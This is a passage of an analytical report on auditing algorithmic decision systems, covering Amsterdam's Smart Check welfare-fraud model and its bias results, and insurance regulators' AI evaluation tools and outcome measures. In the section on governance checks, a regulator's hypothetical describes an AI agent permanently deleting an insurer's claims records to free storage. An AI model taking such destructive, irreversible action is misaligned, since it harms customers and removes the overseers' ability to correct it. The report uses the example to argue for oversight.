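Its weakness is that it divides by everyone in the group, including people who did warrant investigation:

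false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group that did not warrant investigation

The table implies that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation. If the city had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, it would still have flagged 26% of blameless Dutch applicants and 34% of blameless non-Dutch applicants. This matters much less among ordinary applicants, because if more than nine in ten people in every group are blameless, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged is close to the share of blameless applicants flagged.

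### Bias in the first model and in the caseworkers

In 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

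Unusually, the city also ran the same test on its caseworkers. They were biased too, but against Dutch nationals and women. Without this baseline, the city would not have known that the model would replace one bias with another.

The caseworkers' bias may have caused the model's opposite bias. Suppose 10 in every 100 Dutch applicants and 10 in every 100 non-Dutch applicants warrant investigation. Caseworkers find all of them, but also investigate 10 blameless Dutch applicants and 5 blameless non-Dutch ones. In the records of these investigations, 50% of the Dutch files and 67% of the non-Dutch files are then labelled as warranting investigation. A model trained on these records would rate non-Dutch applicants as riskier because caseworkers had investigated fewer blameless ones. The same reasoning would explain why a process biased against women produced a model biased against men. Nobody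 has confirmed this explanation. Sennay Ghebreab, a researcher whom the city consulted, worried about the more familiar problem that a model will reproduce the bias in its records, but that alone would have produced a model biased against Dutch nationals and women.

### Reweighting the training data

The developers tried to correct the bias by reweighting, which makes some training records count for more than others. A common method sets the weights so that the label no longer depends on group membership. In this invented example, half of the 200 files carry the label, so each of the four combinations of group and label should count as 50 files.

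| Kind of file | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions. After reweighting, an input that is only a proxy for nationality no longer helps predict the label, so the model is less likely to use it. The method doesn't check whether the labels were correct.

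In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, saw these results as permission to continue.

The correction widened other gaps. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that difference grew. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is a little too strong, because a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once.

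The city did not try to correct the bias against men. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing one characteristic can hide unfairness to people in overlapping groups. Suppose the model wrongly flags 14% of Dutch men, 6% of Dutch women, 6% of migrant men and 14% of migrant women. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 10% for men, women, Dutch people and migrants alike, but migrant women are more than twice as likely as migrant men to face a needless investigation.

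### The live pilot

The model assessed nearly 1,600 real applications between the spring and late summer of 2023 (accounts differ on the exact months), and unlike in earlier tests, its flags had consequences.

| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more often | Men 14% more often |
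| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | Gap not corrected |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals more often | Women 22% more often |

The model also failed at its main task, which was to reduce investigations. It increased them, and the chance that a flagged application deserved investigation barely changed. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model no more effective than the caseworkers.

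The city's own account is more favorable. According to the city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts can't both be right about the number of false positives, since more flags at the same accuracy mean more wrong flags.

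The conflict might come from confusing the proportion of false positives with their number, since one of the pilot's goals was to lower the proportion. Suppose caseworkers would have flagged 112 of the 1,600 applications, 50% of them wrongly, and the model flagged 170, 47% of them wrongly. The proportion of wrong flags would fall slightly, but the number of people wrongly flagged would rise from 56 to 80. The journalists' version seems more reliable because it is based on the pilot's totals, which they have published.

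The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. But the Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. The city's register mentions only staff checking the model's results, which would not show which applicants caseworkers would have flagged on their own. A better pilot would have randomly assigned applications to the model or a caseworker and had the same experts check both sets of flags.

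### Why the test results did not hold

The training data was part of the problem. More than half of the files were labelled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The model had learned to distinguish strong suspicions from weak ones, but it now had to screen everyone, including the great majority whom caseworkers would not have suspected.

This changes what a score means. Suppose half of the training files are investigation-worthy and the score works as a probability. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of ordinary applications warrant investigation, the same evidence implies much lower odds:

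1.27 × 0.07/0.93 ≈ 0.096, or a chance of about 9%

An applicant just above the threshold would therefore have about a 9% chance of warranting investigation, rather than 56%. To flag only people whose actual chance was above 56%, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. In the pilot, the model's flags were about as accurate as the caseworkers', a better result than this calculation might suggest. But Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low and that raising it would have been an easy way to reduce the number of flags.

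The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting might have overcorrected for nationality if the 2023 applicants differed from those in the training files. For instance, the number of past addresses might have been a weaker indicator of nationality in 2023. But that would not explain why the gap between men and women also reversed, since the developers had not corrected for sex.

Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 44 women and 36 men. Women would then be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, as in the real pilot, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval would run from 20% less likely to 88% more likely. By the rule of thumb used earlier for medical trials, the city would need about 15,000 applications to detect such a gap reliably.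 De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months of testing, which at the pilot's pace would have added only about 4,000 to 6,000 applications.

The people judging the flags may also have affected the results. A flag counts as wrong only if an employee decides that the application did not warrant investigation. Experts made that decision in a separate exercise during the test, while the enforcement department made it as part of its ordinary work during the pilot. If employees were more inclined to clear women or Dutch nationals, more of those groups' flags would count as mistakes even if the model had treated everyone alike.

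### The objection to the purpose

In late 2021, city staff presented the model to the Participation Council, a 15-member group of welfare recipients and advocates. After further meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project. It argued that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory and that the city was using algorithms on citizens without enough transparency or democratic control. It also thought the project was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

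The city removed age and some other variables but continued. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" after past scandals. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the argument about proportionality. At a fraud rate of 3%, even a perfect model would process the data of 970 innocent people for every 30 cases of fraud it found.

None of the fairness measures could test this objection, because they only compare groups with each other. A model can pass whether it wrongly flags 5% of every group or 20%. Deciding whether the city should score applicants at all would require other evidence, such as how much debt the investigations prevent, how blameless applicants cope with delayed payments, and whether clearer forms would prevent most of the errors. The pilot's published goals covered effectiveness, false positives, bias and transparency. They did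 not include debt, although keeping people out of debt was the reason for the project.

De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but do not apply for it instead. It might use much of the same data, but its mistakes would be far less harmful, because someone wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an inspector.

Other critics object to risk profiling in general. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that the practice threatens the presumption of innocence, privacy and the right to social security, and that secrecy leaves people unable to challenge it. On this view, a better fairness score would not have made Smart Check acceptable. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which uses Smart Check as an example, reports that the prospect of a right of appeal only slightly increased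 benefit recipients' trust in such systems.

A Dutch commission took a middle position on a related use, re-examining people who already receive benefits. It would allow profiling under strict conditions, including that the authority also checks some people at random (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*). Random checks show how many problems the model misses and keep it from learning only from people it has already flagged. But they also subject some people to investigation only by chance, which the Participation Council would presumably have disliked too.

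### Was stopping a success?

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The measurement arguably worked, because the city looked for bias in live use, found signs of it and stopped after about 1,600 applications. By contrast, Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

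This reading is mostly right, but the bias test was not conclusive. The city stopped because it could not rule out discrimination with certainty, which no test can do. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (October 2023), the city's executive had accepted its audit office's advice to discuss with the council how much certainty about bias to demand. It promised to do so in the first half of 2024, but the project was over by then. A more useful rule would have set, before the pilot began, the largest acceptable gap and the number of applications needed to test for it. The pilot would then probably have ended with too little information to decide on bias, which is also a possible result in the equivalence tests proposed for insurers.

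The bias result was one reason to stop. Another was that the model caused more investigations without finding a higher share of problems, so it would have failed at its purpose even if it had treated every group identically.

The city roughly estimated that the experiment cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green city council member, wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person. She also worried that the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as which kinds of profiling are justified.

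### The caseworkers' bias afterwards

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was uncomfortable with the decision because it returned the screening to caseworkers, whom the city had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than humans. Responding to the same point, Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the council had always called the existing system discriminatory.

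Berkers and Chen are right that a biased model should be compared with the process it would replace. Here the comparison gives little support for the model, because in the pilot it was biased against the same groups as the caseworkers were and flagged more people. But the city's measurements were as good a reason to correct the caseworkers' bias as the model's, and the city did much less about the caseworkers' bias.

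Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the council from 2024, describes how the welfare department tries to prevent bias. A second employee checks each decision on an application, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and staff do not ask applicants about religion or origin. These precautions are sensible, but none of them shows whether caseworkers still needlessly investigate some groups more often than others. The second employee may share the first one's assumptions, and the people who most need the course may not choose to take it. The draft contains a note about possibly adding a reference to the Smart Check analysis, which had measured whether caseworkers needlessly investigated some groups more often.

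According to the letter, the department received 301 complaints between 2021 and 2023 about how staff treated people, and only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their description. This is weak evidence that discrimination is rare, because an applicant under investigation cannot know whether staff would have investigated someone else with the same papers. The city planned to add to its budget indicators the share of people who feel that staff treated them correctly. That would measure something applicants care about, but the overall share could stay high while one group fared badly.

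Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Bodaar said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again, and the city's register lists Smart Check as out of use. The city could still repeat the test it ran on its caseworkers, because that test doesn't require a model. Experts would re-examine a few thousand recent screening decisions without seeing the applicants' names or nationalities, and the city would compare how often each group had faced a needless investigation.

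## Insurance regulators: checking governance or checking results

Amsterdam ran the tests on its own model and let journalists see the totals. Insurers also test their own models, but outsiders rarely learn the results, so much depends on what regulators ask for. A regulator can ask how an insurer manages its AI systems, or what has happened to the insurer's customers. State regulators in the US have designed a questionnaire that is mostly about management, while the UK's Consumer Duty is mostly about customers. (Colorado's draft test and Singapore's method fall in between, because they measure what a system decides.)

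American states regulate insurance separately and cooperate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Its AI Systems Evaluation Tool is a set of forms that a state can send to an insurer, usually as part of a wider examination. No state has to use it, according to *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (Hilton, 2025). At the end of August 2026, the NAIC (2026) presented a fifth version, renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which has four forms, called exhibits.

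| Exhibit | What the insurer supplies | Closest it comes to customers' results |
|---|---|---|
| A | Counts of AI systems and models in 13 areas of business, and a list of models | Number of models with "direct consumer impact" |
| B | An account of how it governs AI, as an essay or a checklist | How it tracks complaints caused by AI |
| C | Fifteen answers about each high-risk model | Testing of the model, and any regulatory action over it |
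| D | Which of 25 kinds of data its models use | Nothing |

Regulators can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI. In Exhibit B, the insurer describes its board's role, its staff training and its checks on vendors, citing the document and page where each policy appears. Exhibit C covers a model's version number, vendor, start date and last test, and how the insurer checks for unfair discrimination or declining performance. Exhibit D covers types of data, including aerial photographs, voice analysis and race. Its answers would reveal a model that uses race directly, but not one that produces a similar result by using postcodes.

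Nearly all of these answers are counts, documents or descriptions of tests. None of the questions cover how many claims a system refused, how many refusals were wrong, how long customers waited or how many gave up. If 40% of an insurer's refusals were mistakes, it could fill in every form without finding out. The question in Exhibit C about fines, orders and other action over a model comes closest to measuring a result, but a regulator usually acts only after someone else has discovered the harm.

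An earlier draft also included columns for consumer complaints. According to the NAIC's (2025) summary of comments, health insurers and consumer representatives raised concerns about the burden or clarity of these requests, and regulators generally agreed to remove them. The requests do pose a difficulty, because customers who complain about a refused claim seldom know whether software was involved. But the insurer knows, or should know, and could match complaints to its own records of which claims the system handled.

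States can add their own questions to the forms, which supplement examinations that do look at results. Under the NAIC's handbook for these examinations, examiners sample claim files and use a benchmark error rate of 7%. An examiner could draw that sample from the claims an AI system handled, which would be much like the random review of Medicare denials.

### Who decides what is harmful or high-risk

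The tool defines an "Adverse Consumer Outcome" as an AI system's "decision (output)" that is subject to insurance rules and harms the consumer in a way that violates those rules. Under this report's definitions, that is an output rather than an outcome. The definition probably doesn't cover a claimant who gives up after a third automated request for photographs, because she has received no decision. It also excludes lawful harm, so a similar definition in Britain would not cover most of the refused storm claims.

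The definition relies on law that insurers already have to follow, so they can't dismiss it as a regulator's personal idea of fairness. But counting Adverse Consumer Outcomes requires first determining which decisions were unlawful, and none of the exhibits includes a procedure for that. The August draft also dropped an earlier definition about how severe the harm to a consumer might be.

Insurers decide which of their models are high-risk, and therefore which ones Exhibit C covers. The August draft limits this freedom. Regulators can ask for a list of models with the insurer's risk rating for each, and they want that rating to describe inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls. An insurer should therefore not rate a claims model as low-risk just because an employee approves its refusals.

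The draft also says insurers should consider materiality when they rate risk, and it defines materiality as a dollar amount large enough to affect an examiner's view of the insurer's finances. This definition makes sense for a model that manages investments, but it can understate the risk that a claims model poses to customers. Suppose the threshold is $50 million and a model wrongly refuses 2,000 claims of $5,000 each. Customers lose $10 million, which is well below the threshold, and the insurer's finances improve.

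The definition of "direct consumer impact" may leave a larger gap. It includes systems that make a decision or suggest one to a human, but not those that only provide information, which the draft classes as "support". UnitedHealth says nH Predict only helps plan care and that its forecasts are estimates. An insurer with a similar tool could call it "support" and leave it out of the count, even if managers expected staff to keep to the forecast. A regulator could challenge that label, but would first have to learn how staff use the tool.

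### The pilot

The NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), a February plan, listed ten participating states. California and Louisiana joined later, and the twelve states began working together in March. According to minutes of the NAIC's August meeting, some states used the tool in examinations they had already planned, while others sent it as a separate questionnaire. Each state could change the questions, which helps it investigate its own concerns but makes answers harder to compare.

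The pilot's stated aims were to find out whether the tool helps insurers explain their governance and helps regulators understand it, to improve the tool, and to identify what training regulators need. These aims are reasonable for a first trial, but they don't include checking whether insurers with better answers treat customers better, which Jacobs and Wallach would call predictive validity. Regulators could have started by comparing the answers with complaint rates or with the errors that examiners found in claim files. Without such a comparison, nobody knows whether a good Exhibit B indicates anything more than a good compliance department.

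In September the NAIC broadened the pilot, as Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported. The August draft defines generalised linear models (GLMs), the regression formulas that insurers have long used to set prices, as a kind of machine learning, and has insurers count them separately. The trade association for mutual insurers had asked regulators to restore a definition of GLMs to the tool in order to make clear that they are not AI. Its representative Lindsey Stephani said in Insurance Business' *NAIC targets March launch for AI evaluation pilot* that predictive models can be simple, rule-based code that companies have used for years.

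Stephani is right that this means more work for insurers, but a simple formula can discriminate as easily as a complicated one. In the British car insurance example, an ordinary average for each postcode was enough to produce proxy discrimination. Counting GLMs separately seems a fair compromise, because a regulator who only wants to know about newer systems can ignore that column.

### Objections from insurers and consumer advocates

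In a joint letter, *NAIC Big Data and AI (H) Working Group's AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, eight insurance trade groups including ACLI, AHIP and NAMIC also objected to how regulators were developing the pilot and asked to see another draft. Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle (2025), writing for the life insurers' association, argued in *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* that participation should be voluntary, that states should not punish companies for what the pilot revealed, and that the financial questions belonged in a separate tool. They also wanted Exhibit D dropped as too burdensome.

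The request for protection from penalties has some merit during a pilot, since companies that fear punishment will have their lawyers write the answers. The request is harder to defend if an examiner finds that an insurer has been refusing valid claims. Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) warned insurers that a state could make participation mandatory.

The life insurers called for an "outcome-focused" tool, but their edits would have made it easier to miss harmful outcomes. One edit would have excluded algorithms that "do not make autonomous decisions". Nearly every insurer says a human makes the final decision, so this could have removed most of the systems that matter to customers. Regulators did not adopt that limit, but they accepted a more practical suggestion to let a company offer its existing inventory of AI systems in place of Exhibit A.

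Insurers may be unable to provide some information. Mondaq's *Blue Cross Advocates for Less Regulation of AI by States* describes a worry that answering the questions would breach confidentiality agreements with AI vendors. Commenters also pointed out that the makers of large general-purpose models don't disclose where all their training data came from, so an insurer using one can't fully complete Exhibit D. The insurer can still test such a model on its own claims without knowing the training data, which is a point in favour of measuring results.

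Consumer advocates wanted more attention to what happens to people. The NAIC's summary of comments on an earlier draft lists adverse outcomes, transparency, fairness and accessible ways for consumers to seek redress, along with a call for end-to-end testing, which covers the whole process and not only the model. For example, a model might correctly flag a claim as needing one more document, but the letter goes to an old address and the system closes the file. Testing the model alone would miss this failure. Eric Ellsworth commented on the difficulty of establishing "sources of truth" in automated prior authorisation, where an insurer's files and a doctor's may differ on what the patient needs.

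Other advocates objected to the whole approach. *Switching Sides* (Hilton, 2025) called the NAIC's work on AI "devoid of any guidance" and blamed the NAIC's closeness to the industry. The criticism is partly fair to the tool, which has no pass mark. An insurer can report that it last tested a model three years ago, and the forms include no standard for judging whether that is too long.

Regulators planned to consider a final version at the NAIC's autumn meeting in November 2026. It is unclear whether they adopted it.

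Two states that took part in the pilot have meanwhile continued on their own. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported in November that the state was asking insurers how they use AI. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026), published on 4 December, described a proposal that would require insurers to keep testing their AI and to have a way of halting AI actions they had not authorised. Connecticut's proposal could produce much better evidence than a questionnaire, depending on what insurers have to test. Checking a random sample of a claims model's refusals each month would show how many were wrong, whereas comparing the model with claims handlers' old decisions would mostly show that it still agrees with them.

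The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It sets requirements for these systems on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and requires an assessment of their effects on fundamental rights. The EU postponed the start date for these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

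### Why check governance at all?

The best argument for checking governance is that a regulator can do it before anyone gets hurt. At the NAIC's August meeting, Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, compared two failures. In the first, a chatbot gives a customer false information, and an employee later corrects it. In the second, an AI agent permanently deletes the insurer's claims records to free up storage. Statistics on results might eventually reveal the chatbot's mistakes, but they would come too late to prevent the deletion, and even one is unacceptable. A regulator could instead ask beforehand whether the agent has permission to delete records and whether the company keeps a copy elsewhere.

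This argument gets stronger as insurers give AI systems more freedom to act. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the same meeting about a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and the Bank of England of more than 177,000 tools for AI agents. Over 16 months, the share of usage involving tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter to 65%. Imsirovic said that agents in insurance are mostly still in early pilots, so there are few results to examine yet.

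Governance checks also suit cases where results come too late, as in life insurance, or are too few to analyse, as at an insurer that refuses only a few dozen claims a year. Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, argues in InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* that regulators need to understand what companies are doing before they write new law. That is sensible as long as regulators don't use it as a reason to wait indefinitely.

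The weakness of checking governance is that documents can look the same at a careful company and a careless one. Imsirovic made the same point, and said insurers most consistently tell him that a human is in the loop. He hears most of this in conversation and has seen little documentation. Amsterdam's welfare department would have done well on Exhibit B, but its model failed in use.

Imsirovic would ask for evidence that controls have changed something. An insurer should be able to show a case where a person overruled the system or monitoring led the company to adjust a threshold. A dashboard that never leads to action is weak evidence. The August draft includes a question about whether a human is in the loop, but none about how often that human disagrees with the system.

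If reviewers overrule only 1% of refusals, this low disagreement rate may mean that the system is excellent or that the reviewers are approving whatever it recommends. The insurer could test this by adding 100 files with deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue, then correcting any that reviewers missed before letters went out. The low rate would be reassuring if reviewers caught 90 of the files, but if they caught only 15, human review would be providing very little protection.

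### What the Consumer Duty asks for

The UK's Consumer Duty took effect for products on sale in July 2023. It requires financial firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers", and the FCA divides those outcomes into four areas: products and services, price and value, customers' understanding, and support. Firms must monitor what customers experience, including whether some groups do worse than others, and their boards must review the results at least once a year.

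The Duty applies whether a decision comes from an employee, a spreadsheet or a language model, so neither the American dispute about whether GLMs are AI nor an argument about "support" versus "augmentation" could arise under it. If customers with valid claims are not getting paid, the firm has a problem whatever it calls its software. The best argument for regulating by results is that results are what affect customers, and a firm can't excuse poor ones by producing a policy document.

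The FCA's reviews of insurers found that firms don't always measure results, even when the rules tell them to. General rules like the Duty also may not be enough for AI. In January 2026 the FCA asked Sheldon Mills to lead a review of AI's long-term effects on retail financial services, including how regulation might need to change.

For general insurance, such as home and motor cover, the FCA also publishes "value measures" for each product. There are four main ones:

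- claims frequency = claims / policies
- acceptance rate = accepted claims / claims
- average payout = total paid / accepted claims
- complaints rate = complaints about claims / claims

Multiplying the first three gives the average amount paid per policy. Suppose a home insurer has 100,000 policies and receives 5,000 claims. It accepts 3,400 of them, or 68%, which is within the FCA's range of 62–71% for home insurance products in 2025. If the average payout is £4,000, the insurer pays 5% × 68% × £4,000 = £136 per policy. A customer paying £250 a year can work out that this is about 54% of their premium. All figures except the FCA's range are invented.

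Regulators can use such measures to identify a bad product without examining how it works or the model used to price it. GAP insurance covers the difference between a car's value when it is written off and what the owner originally paid or still owes. FCA data showed that insurers were paying out only 6% of GAP premiums in claims. In early 2024, insurers with about 80% of the market agreed to suspend sales at the FCA's request.

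They are much less sensitive to a faulty AI system that handles only some claims. Suppose the home insurer's system handles 1,000 of the 5,000 claims and wrongly refuses 50 that it would previously have paid. This is a serious fault, affecting 5% of the claims the system handles, but it lowers the overall acceptance rate only from 68% to 67%. The FCA has published firms' rates in bands five percentage points wide, so the insurer would stay in the 65–70% band.

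A single measure can improve while customers do worse. Suppose the system begins accepting 150 small claims of £200 that handlers used to refuse, and refusing 100 valid claims of £10,000. The acceptance rate rises to 69%, but the total paid falls by £970,000 and the average payout drops from £4,000 to about £3,660. Someone who looked at both the acceptance rate and the average payout would notice a change, although a year with fewer serious fires could produce the same figures.

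Some harms don't show up in the value measures. The measures cover only policyholders, so they exclude people whom an underwriting model wrongly turns away. They are also averages for a whole product, without separate figures for ethnic groups, disabled customers or people who struggle with online forms.

### Tracing a result to a model

When an acceptance rate falls, a regulator needs to know whether the AI system caused the drop. A storm, a new policy wording or a change of staff could have the same effect. The system may also be only one step in the decision, with a handler who follows its output only on busy days.

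The insurer could find out by randomly assigning claims to AI-supported or ordinary handling. Distinguishing a 65% acceptance rate from 68% takes about 4,000 claims in each group, by the rule of thumb used earlier for medical trials. The insurer with 5,000 claims a year would need more than a year and a half, while one with 100,000 could do it in about a month. The trial would also show whether AI-supported claimants waited longer or gave up more often.

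A cheaper method is to have the system and a handler judge the same claims separately. If they agree on 90% of 5,000 claims, a senior handler can decide the other 500 without knowing which answer came from the system. This would show how often each was wrong when they disagreed, but not the mistakes they share or how claimants react to the system's letters.

A regulator can also compare insurers. Many of them buy from the same vendors, and Imsirovic pointed out that a vendor's update can change how a system behaves even if the insurer does nothing. Suppose that in the months after an update to a vendor's claims model, the average acceptance rate falls from 70% to 65% at insurers that use the model and from 71% to 69% at insurers that don't. The bad weather that affected everyone probably explains two of the five points, and the update may have caused the other three. This assumes the two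 groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, so the regulator should check whether they did in earlier years.

To make that comparison, the regulator would need to know which insurers use the model and when each version went live. Exhibit C includes the vendor's name, the version number and the date the insurer began using the model, but not the dates of later updates. In their Market Conduct Annual Statements, American insurers already report claims closed without payment and the time taken to pay, so a state could combine the two sets of records if it also asked for update dates. The FCA has results for each product, but its value measures don't record which model, if any, handled the claims.
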